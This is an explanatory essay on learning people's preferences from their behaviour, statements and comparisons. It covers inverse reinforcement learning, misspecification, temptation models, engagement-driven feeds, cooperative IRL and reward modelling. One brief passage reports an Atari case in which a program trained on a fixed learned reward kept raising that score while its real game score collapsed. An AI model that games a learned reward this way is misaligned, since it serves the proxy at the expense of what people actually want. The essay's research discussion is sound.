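All of these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use *planner* for the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including every bias and mistake. Behaviour then has two unknown causes, the planner and the reward function, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

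At least three descriptions of the driver who met 1,000 lorries predict exactly the choices she made.

| | Utility of a lost minute | Utility of a close pass | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible driver | −1 | −2 | Favours the options she likes |
| Perverse driver | +1 | +2 | Favours the options she dislikes |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever she likes |

A machine that used the perverse description to serve her would waste her time and seek out close passes. Watching her on other roads would not rule that description out, because a perfectly perverse driver with the opposite utility acts the same as the sensible one on every road. The rule-follower also matches her on every road if the rule is long enough to cover them all.

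Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever policy a machine follows for the driver, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing two signs in the program for the sensible driver gives the perverse one, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The description of the rule-follower is at least as simple, because any description has to contain enough information to reproduce the driver's behaviour, and this one contains little else.

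They argue that the description most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify how far the driver departs from her own interests in each situation. For example, a full account of how an irrelevant number changes what people offer for a product would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument that simplicity cannot separate the sensible driver from the perverse one is close to a proof, although it depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that the acceptable description is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that human biases are complex and that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have failed to find a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes.

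They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The assumption that drivers usually favour what they like rules out the perverse driver, and few people would object to it. Less extreme errors are harder to rule out. If the lorry driver sees the danger accurately, her rate is two minutes per close pass. But if she perceives only half the danger, she would presumably give up about four minutes once she understood it. Her 1,000 choices fit both accounts equally well, so the analyst needs separate evidence about how drivers perceive risk.

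Some researchers take such assumptions from psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods that estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as a failure to plan far ahead. Another approach initially assumes that people choose well apart from random errors, then lets the model adapt to systematic mistakes. An analyst who relies on such an assumption should state it next to the result, as in "four minutes per close pass, if drivers see half the danger", so that others can recalculate the rate if the assumption proves wrong.

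### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed choice model and how a person really chooses. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how much of it the standard models can tolerate without learning the wrong reward. The model in which people always choose perfectly tolerates none. The logit that Ramachandran and Amir used still leads to a reward with the correct best policies as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and every other action at least occasionally. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the analyst can be wrong only about the scale.

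None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for where actions lead. For example, on the driver's usual road, a lorry has a one-in-three chance of turning off after each kilometre. Suppose a program correctly learns how much she minds lost minutes and close passes, but also learns a false reward of 2 each time the lorry stays and a false penalty of 4 when it turns off. Over an average wait of three kilometres, the lorry stays twice and turns off once, so the false amounts cancel and the learned rewards fit her choices perfectly.

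On another road, the chance is only one in six. The average wait is six kilometres, and the false amounts add up to 5 × 2 − 4 = 6, which offsets the six minutes lost. The program would therefore score staying behind at zero and recommend it. By the driver's own utility, staying behind loses 6, while careful overtaking loses 3.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies or policy ranking as the true reward. They expected small mistakes to do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

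They proved that if the discount factor or the probabilities are wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. In the worst case, the learned reward may have almost nothing to do with the true one, because false rewards can be arbitrarily large. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, for example, a potential of −1,000 at junction B cancels out. If the driver's real factor is 0.98, the same potential makes the motorway look 10 units worse. Few analysts could rule out such an error, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

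Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the logit and maximum causal entropy, such errors rule out any guarantee below 1, so the learned ranking could be almost completely backwards. Two opposite reward functions can produce nearly the same behaviour if both are so weak that the person chooses almost at random. Excluding weak reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a function can contain large potentials that cancel out while the part that affects choices is tiny.

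These results describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the results may improve if the analyst can restrict the possible rewards. The lorry driver's weighted sum shows how much such a restriction can help. If the real chance of the lorry turning off is 35% and the analyst assumes one in three, the estimated rate is 2 minutes per close pass instead of about 1.86. A 5% error in the probability produces an error of about 8% in the rate, which is small enough for most planning programs.

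The sampling problem is also mild for this driver, because she clearly avoids pushing through. It is worse for a driver who chose each of the three options about equally often, since a few extra lorries could change whether she seemed to like or dislike close passes.

But the restriction helps only if the driver's real utility satisfies it. If she avoids the motorway because she dreads its tunnel, a program that includes only minutes and close passes will model her detours using the wrong attributes.

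### Which numbers survive

Shaping does not change the comparison between whole routes. Whatever potential B has, the motorway through B is three minutes better than the back road, even though nobody can tell how the driver's utility divides between the two parts of the trip. If the choice model is right, a program can therefore rank all her routes on a familiar network. The ranking also holds if she starts from somewhere else on that network, because changing the starting point does not change where each action leads. Skalse and Abate show that the ranking is not guaranteed to hold on roads where actions lead somewhere new, unless the analyst restricts the possible rewards.

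Behaviour can also identify some trade-off rates. If the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes and the driver's choices vary enough, her rate of two minutes per close pass does not depend on the utility's scale or on any constant added to it. The estimate still depends on the model of the road and on the assumption that she sees the danger correctly. If she always chooses perfectly, her choices usually give only a range for the rate.

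A traveller's choices between trips do not reveal her overall level of satisfaction. Adding the same amount to the utility of every trip would leave those choices unchanged, so they cannot show whether she enjoys travelling or is picking the least unpleasant option. A record of when she stayed at home would help, but it would only show how she ranks each trip against staying at home.

Behaviour alone also cannot settle how one person's utility compares with another's. Suppose one traveller would pay €60 to avoid a connection and another would pay €30. An airline with one direct seat left can use these figures to predict who will pay more for it. But they don't show who dislikes connections more, because the first traveller may be richer and miss €60 less than the second would miss €30.

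Amin and Singh treat the unit of a person's utility as a free choice, like counting money in dollars or cents. This is harmless when a program predicts what one person will do, but a planner who adds up several people's utilities needs a common unit. For convenience, Amin and Singh set each agent's worst situation at 0 and best at 1. A planner who used that scale to compare travellers would be assuming that the gap between best and worst matters equally to all of them, which their choices could not confirm.

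## When is what people do a poor guide to what they want?

Someone may smoke every day but wish to quit. A program that learned only from his behaviour would correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow, but might wrongly infer that he doesn't want to stop. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to show what can go wrong when inverse reinforcement learning treats people's mistakes as random noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but mistakes that always go in the same direction don't, so more data can make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

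No observer can separate biases from preferences without making assumptions, but researchers have identified situations in which behaviour is a poor guide to preferences, and have measured some of the resulting errors.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues built two kinds of systematic mistake into their choice model. In their example, a person walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may give in to temptation. The streets contain a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop, one slightly closer to the starting point.

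They represented temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away counts 1 ÷ (1 + kd) as much as an immediate one, where k sets the strength of the effect. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so a person takes $100 today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then changes her mind on day 30. The constant discount factor in a standard Markov decision process never produces this reversal, because each extra day reduces the value by the same proportion.

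In one example, a diner called Alice takes the shortest route to a café but stops on the way to eat at a donut shop, even though another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. If she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's walk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donut is worth 6 to her when she eats it and −4 one step later, when she regrets it, while the café is worth 1 at first and 6 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 7 in total and the donut 2. At the start, the café is six steps away and worth 1/7 + 6/8 ≈ 0.89, while the nearer donut shop is three steps away and worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4, while the café, now two steps away, is worth only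 1/3 + 6/4 ≈ 1.83.

Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she does not foresee this change. Beth, a *sophisticated* diner with similar preferences, knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour puts the café eight steps away, the café is still worth about 0.71 to her at the start, slightly more than the nearer donut shop.

Given a walk, the program uses Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels. It found two possible explanations for Alice's walk, a lot of noise or naive discounting. For naive discounting to explain it, she had to prefer the café to the donut shop, but not by enough to resist a donut. In another test, a diner ate at the donut shop on two walks and took the detour to the café on a third. The program calculated a 59% probability that she preferred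 the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the diner was well informed and had seen evidence that she preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. Another 71 people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the diner had a false belief, such as thinking the noodle shop was open, or that she preferred one donut shop to the other. The program's three most probable types of explanation were also the judges' three most common.

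In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54%) concluded that the diner preferred the café, which is hardly different from an even split. The closeness of this figure to the program's 59% also means little, because 54% is the share of judges who reached the conclusion, while 59% is the probability the program gave it. The result does show that many judges did more than count visits. But the diner was invented, so nobody could check whether the judges or the program were right about her preference.

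### Options that the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because he doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he compared the two will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about his *choice set*, the options he chose from. In a logit model, an error in this set changes the preferences inferred from his choice.

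A program can draw the wrong conclusion from a choice if it assumes that the person saw every option. Suppose a traveller on a booking website takes a connecting flight for €300 and never scrolls down to a direct flight for €310. The program starts with a 50% probability that avoiding a connection is worth €60 to her and a 50% probability that it is worth nothing. It also assumes that each euro she spends reduces her utility by 0.05 units. If it assumes that she saw both flights, her choice lowers the probability of the €60 value to 11%. The probability should have stayed at 50%, because she saw only one flight.

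Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulations where a person chose the best available path across a grid, past patches of lava. They generated the person's real options and the robot's list of those options at random. They then calculated the robot's *regret*, the reward it lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

| Did the person have the best option? | Robot's list of the person's options | Mean regret |
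|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some wrongly added | 2.06 |

Each average comes from 24 runs, and the median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did little harm. A few runs with very high regret raised the average in the last row, and the worst had a regret of 24.7 points. The robot does worst when the person's choice is the least attractive of the options it assumes she had, because it then learns the opposite of what she wants. For example, a traveller who dislikes connections will take a trip with two if the only alternative has three. If a program leaves out the trip with three and wrongly assumes that she could have flown direct, it will infer that she likes connections.

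The researchers also tried a more realistic error. A simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that the person had also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This small difference lowered the robot's score by 0.67 points.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. That wouldn't have helped the robot that watched the shopper, because its list was already too long. A booking website could do better by recording which flights appeared on the traveller's screen, although it still wouldn't know which ones she read.

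### From driver to passenger

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied 15 students in a driving simulator to find out whether people want a car to copy their own driving. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course that included changing lanes behind a slow car and turning at intersections. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car repeated some of these tasks in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed jerky movements so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

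The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at intersections. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet in each of the four tests, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their real style.

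The students therefore wanted the car to drive the way they thought they drove. A manufacturer that asked them how the car should drive might have been told "like me", copied their actual driving, and given many of them a ride they liked less.

The evidence is limited because the study was small and its p-value was calculated as if each student's four tests were independent. The difference was significant in only two of the tests, and in another the students preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. They also chose from only four styles, in a simulator that did not move. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that people want a car to copy them.

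The students may have made no mistake when they drove. A driver who leaves a short gap knows when she is about to brake, but her passenger does not. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. If being in control changes how much a short gap bothers someone, no one can measure that effect from her own driving, because she was in control the whole time.

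### When more use means less benefit

Social media and video sites learn what people want mainly from what they click and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a site to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

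In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive side, and the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful side until that side has seen enough, and after each item, it wants another with probability q. Viewing each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have done instead.

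The thoughtful side wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive side then adds p ÷ (1 − p) more. The average results are

items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

The user stays away from the site if the expected net benefit is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the model gives these results.

| Probability that an item is tempting | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
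|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items viewed | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

As the items become more tempting, the user stays longer and benefits less, until she suddenly quits. The site could also raise the number of items she views from five to nine without any temptation, by offering content that stays interesting for longer. That would require a q of about 0.89 and raise her net benefit to 18. A session of nine tempting items would give her a net benefit of only 6, so session length does not show how much she gained.

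Longer sessions can be worse even without temptation, for example when a site offers a long series of instructional videos and one short video would have been enough. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that session length is a good guide when little of the content is tempting and all of it has about the same value. Their model does not show which case describes any real site. They also assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the user's real ones, and the user's behaviour does not reveal whether that is true.

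### What people engage with and what they say they value

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what users did on Twitter, now called X, with what they said they wanted. Twitter's ranking favoured posts that the company predicted a user would repost, reply to or spend time on. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts in this ranking for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that the user followed. The users saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

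Users rated the posts from the ranking very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the recent list. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for politics. The ranking also chose posts that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents.

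The researchers then made each user a new list of the ten posts that user had rated most highly. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The list also had fewer posts from political opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore shield people from disagreement, although the pool held about twenty posts, and a larger one might have included polite posts from opponents that users would have welcomed.

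Some actions agree with people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They compared each user's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model identified in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed reflected their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted from those accounts ran slightly against them (−0.15). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

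Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may see more posts like it. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual actions came from only 149 people.

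Driving records also mix reactions, such as braking sharply behind a lorry, with choices the driver has had time to consider, such as regularly taking a country road instead of the motorway. A program that treats both as equally deliberate may mistake the driver's reflexes for preferences.

### Which choices should count?

In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that explain a person's actions from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that involve different points in time.

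Booking a holiday can involve all five conditions. A traveller may leave a preselected insurance box ticked, lose track of the baggage rules for six fares and rely on a brochure for her first safari. She may also decide in January how early she will get up in August. A daily commute involves fewer of them. Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to choices that people make after long experience. They would also give people's own reports "some standing", according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist (2008).

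In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank a person's options using only that person's choices. Roughly, their rule ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a traveller picks whichever of Lisbon and Porto a website lists first, but never picks Seville when either is available. The rule ranks Lisbon and Porto above Seville but does not rank them against each other. Its rankings never contradict a choice and, under weak assumptions, never go in a circle.

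The disadvantage is that the rule often gives no answer. The driver who met 1,000 lorries took each of her three options at least once, so the rule would not rank any of them. The logit gave a trade-off rate for her only under the assumption that her rarer choices were partly noise.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves gaps and allow for "principled refinements". An analyst might, for example, leave out a booking that the traveller made after misreading the fare. Few people would object to that, but Alice's donut is a harder case. She first headed for the café, then chose the donut at the door, and she may have understood both options equally well each time. An analyst who counts only her first choice is deciding that her earlier preference matters more than her later one.

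### The case for trusting choices

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual problems. The main argument for revealed preference is that judging options by the choices themselves avoids assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to verify.

What people say they want can also be misleading, so it isn't a neutral standard for correcting the evidence from their behaviour. People typically say they would pay more than they really do, and an irrelevant number can change the price they name. The students in the driving simulator often couldn't recognise their own driving. Twitter users may have rejected angry posts in a survey partly to seem reasonable, since their answers had no consequences for them.

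Anyone who overrules a person's choice gains power over that person. If a traveller knowingly chooses a connecting flight to save €50 and a program books the direct one instead, on the assumption that she undervalues her time, she would be right to object. The program's owner might also earn more from the direct flight, and would then have a reason to treat her choices as mistakes.

Designers who rely on behaviour have to make judgements of their own. Someone at X had to decide how much a reply should count compared with a like, and could not work that out from users' behaviour. Choices are most trustworthy when people know their options, have made the choice many times and have experienced the results. The choice of a first safari is less trustworthy, and a half-second click is less trustworthy still.

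### Learning the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues' method can correct for a bias if the researcher has included it in the model and the person's behaviour shows signs of it. Beth's detour is such a sign, because a diner who simply preferred donuts would have little reason to take it. Deleting an app after using it for hours every day is similar evidence. But the detour would also make sense for a diner who expected the noodle shop to be open, so the program needs information about what she believed. The 59% also depends on the program's starting assumptions, and rises if they make high levels of noise less likely.

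People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they are unsure of the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person cannot be sure of the facts and can make two kinds of mistake. For example, a driver behind a lorry may pull out when a car is coming or wait when the road is clear. If 1% is the highest chance of an oncoming car she will accept, pulling out wrongly is 99 times as bad for her as waiting needlessly. If the road were always obviously clear or blocked, she would behave the same way at almost any ratio, so her choices would not reveal hers.

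The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes this ratio easier to learn, and that an observer can sometimes identify it exactly even if the person does not choose optimally. This is more hopeful than the general proof about biases and preferences, but it covers only single decisions between two actions, not a whole trip in which each decision affects the next.

Several of the problems in this section have causes other than biases in how people decide. Even with a better model of temptation, researchers would still have to find out whether the shopper noticed the cheaper peanuts and whether the car's owner wants a longer gap when she is a passenger.

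A program with Alice's exact discount rate would still need a rule for whether to guide her past the donut shop. Evans and colleagues treat her undiscounted utility as her real preference, much as Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's thoughtful side as the real ones. Many people would accept that for a smoker who wishes to quit. They might disagree about a traveller who planned to visit a museum every morning but sleeps late instead, since she may have given in to temptation or found out what she wanted from a holiday.

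## How can statements and behaviour be combined?

If a traveller plans to visit a museum every morning but sleeps late instead, both her plan and her sleeping late are evidence about what she wants. Economists combine such evidence by fitting one set of weights to survey answers and real choices together. Computer scientists similarly combine demonstrations, written goals, comparisons and corrections. Each kind of evidence needs its own assumption about how preferences produce it and how noisy it is.

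### One set of weights, two scales

*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) combines people's recorded trips with their survey answers, following a method that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published in 1990. The method assumes that the same weights lie behind both, but that the two sources may differ in scale:

utility in the survey = μ × utility in real choices.

The scale of real choices is set at 1, so a μ below 1 means the survey answers are noisier than real choices, and a μ above 1 means they are more consistent. A computer searches for the weights and the μ that together make both sets of choices most probable.

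The traveller's bookings gave a weight of 3 for avoiding a connection and 0.01 for each dollar. The table compares these weights with two possible surveys.

| | Avoiding a connection | Each dollar | Value of avoiding a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 3 | 0.01 | $300 |
| First survey | 6 | 0.02 | $300 |
| Second survey | 6 | 0.03 | $200 |

The first survey is consistent with her bookings, since a μ of 2 accounts for both weights. The second is not, because the weight for connections would need a μ of 2 and the weight for dollars a μ of 3. A joint model would still produce an estimate, probably between $200 and $300, so an analyst should first check whether separate weights fit the data much better.

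The analyst could let one weight differ between the two sources. If μ is 2, dollars matter 50% more to her in the second survey than when she books. If μ is 3, connections matter a third less to her in that survey. Both accounts fit the data equally well, and a general rule about survey bias would not show which is right. People usually say they would pay more than they actually do, but the Californian commuters said they would pay less.

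When statements and behaviour agree, each can supply information that the other lacks. Suppose the direct flight has always cost $200 more when a traveller books, and she has taken it 73% of the time. Many pairs of weights, one for a direct flight and one for each dollar, would explain that. In a survey, she picks the direct flight 98% of the time when it costs $100 more and 12% of the time when it costs $400 more. Her answers give weights of about 6 and 0.02, which value a direct flight at $300. Combining that value with her bookings gives weights of 3 and 0.01. If the real price difference rises to $400, the survey alone predicts that she will take the direct flight 12% of the time, while the combined model predicts 27%.

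A joint model can also include options that appear only in the survey, such as the e-scooters and shared electric bikes in the Canadian study. *Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam* (2018) used a joint model of where people travel and how they get there, at a time when Vietnam had no high-speed railway.

*Combining stated and revealed preferences* uses survey answers to find people with similar tastes, even if those answers are biased. It does not assume that the same weights determine both what people say and what they choose. If two travellers give the same answers but face different fares, a difference in their bookings is more likely to come from the fares than from their tastes. The method works fully only when the analyst has both the answers and the bookings of the same people; with separate datasets, it gives a range of estimates.

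### Acting in order to teach

Behaviour can be a slow way to communicate a preference. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that asking a machine for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days as a demonstration. The request is also clearer, because the demonstration does not show whether the person cares about the hour or simply gets up then.

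*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adds that someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is teaching it badly. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee, while the robot asks what the buttons do. Ordinary IRL doesn't account for this exchange because it assumes that she acts as if she were alone.

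*Cooperative IRL* models a person and a robot as two players in a game who share one reward function, the person's. Only the person knows this function, so she may accept a slightly worse result now if her action helps the robot serve her better later.

In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But from two staples the robot can infer only that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

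Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned by maximum entropy IRL from a demonstration on a grid. An ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations led to clearly better results on every measure. No people took part, but *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes similar results with human demonstrators, in which IRL estimated the reward better when people were trying to show a task than when they were just doing it.

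*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that teaching a robot requires the person to think about how it learns as well as about the task, so simply doing the task well may be easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger problems solvable and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. Teaching still emerged in their solutions. But the robot has to recognise when it is being taught. A driving instructor may brake early so that a learner notices a hazard, and a car that took this for her normal driving would overestimate how cautious she is.

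### A written goal as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017 to deal with imperfect written rewards. For each of many possible true rewards, the machine estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward it was given. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

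In one test, the designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt and grass and did not mention lava. The robot then had to cross a map where 5% of the squares were lava. Many reward functions would have worked equally well on dirt and grass, including some that penalised lava, so the robot planned cautiously and avoided the lava, even without a direct indicator for it.

Suppose the traveller tells a booking program to find the cheapest flight with a suitcase included. None of her usual routes involves a night in an airport, so this instruction would have worked equally well for her whether or not she minds one. The program should therefore not infer from her silence that she doesn't mind. If it estimates a 50% chance that such a night would be as bad for her as losing $200, the expected loss is $100, so it should not book a flight that requires one to save $50.

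The method can be too cautious, because it gives a robot a general reason to avoid anything its designer did not foresee. That is sensible when the unforeseen thing is lava, but it would work poorly for planning a holiday, where a booking program can ask the traveller about the night in the airport.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A car can learn roughly how someone drives from watching her merge a few times, but this may not show how much space she wants. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) start with demonstrations and then ask the person to choose between pairs of possible drives. Both update the same probabilities over the weights, but the demonstrations have their own scale, as survey answers do in joint estimation. In most of the simulations, that scale was 0.02, compared with 1 for the comparisons, so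 the method treated demonstrations as very noisy.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that the machine should learn from demonstrations before it asks questions, because it can then use what it has learned to choose better questions. A good question is one whose answer the machine cannot predict but the person can easily give. If a self-driving car has not yet learned whether its passenger prefers to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour, a choice between 24.9 and 25.1 would separate the two possibilities, but the passenger could not tell those speeds apart.

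For a simulated driver, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave weights as accurate as those from 30 comparisons alone. More demonstrations did not always help. For a simulated robot arm that was hard to control, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the second method produced the better robot, and more of them wanted to use it again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that they did not reach for the goal when the obstacle was nearby. But people did not find the second method easier, partly because the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question.

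Comparisons can also correct for a difference between what people do and what they want a machine to do. The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, and they could express this by comparing rides as passengers.

### Between saying and doing

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these choices, usually with a logit model, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

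These comparisons fall between stated and revealed preferences. The person reacts to something concrete and does not have to name any weights, as in a real choice, but she usually doesn't face the consequences, as in a survey. For example, someone who prefers the more confident of two travel plans will not miss a train if that plan's timetable is wrong.

The method relies on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. A traveller can often tell which of two itineraries suits her better, even if she could not have planned either. The assumption is weaker when the result is only a yes or no, which may be as hard to check as to work out.

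A learned reward can also fail when a machine pursues it too hard. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from an Atari game in which a program that was trained on a fixed, learned reward kept scoring higher on that reward while its real score in the game collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can see the new behaviour and mark it down.

### A vacation assistant, from limits to a first plan

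A program that plans the traveller's week in Lisbon can use all of these kinds of evidence, starting with her limits. She has to be home by Sunday evening, and her past bookings may never show that. The program should rule out later flights rather than penalise them, because a large enough saving could outweigh a penalty. If it treated a late return as a $500 loss, it would still choose a late flight that was $600 cheaper. Leike and colleagues make the same case for blocking unacceptable actions, but note that the person then has to know which actions to forbid.

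Her past bookings then provide a first estimate of her trade-off rates, such as $300 to avoid a connection. In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use such records. Each task gave a model a short travel request, a record of about 40 past actions on average (including clicks, favourites and bookings), and tools for searching real hotels, restaurants and attractions in 24 Chinese cities. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4.1 met every requirement only 0.5% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better than every other system they tested.

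A plan also failed if it broke a practical requirement, so the 0.5% does not measure how well GPT-4.1 understood the travellers. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a leading model. The test was too easy in another respect, because a language model played the travellers. It clicked on some unsuitable places but only saved or booked ones that matched its assigned preferences. Real travellers book places they don't like, and they book for their employers and children.

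### Reactions to concrete options

The assistant now has to learn the preferences that neither her limits nor her bookings reveal, and asking directly can mislead it. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who wants an unfurnished home and is asked whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among them, but says "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. The program then passes over the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best.

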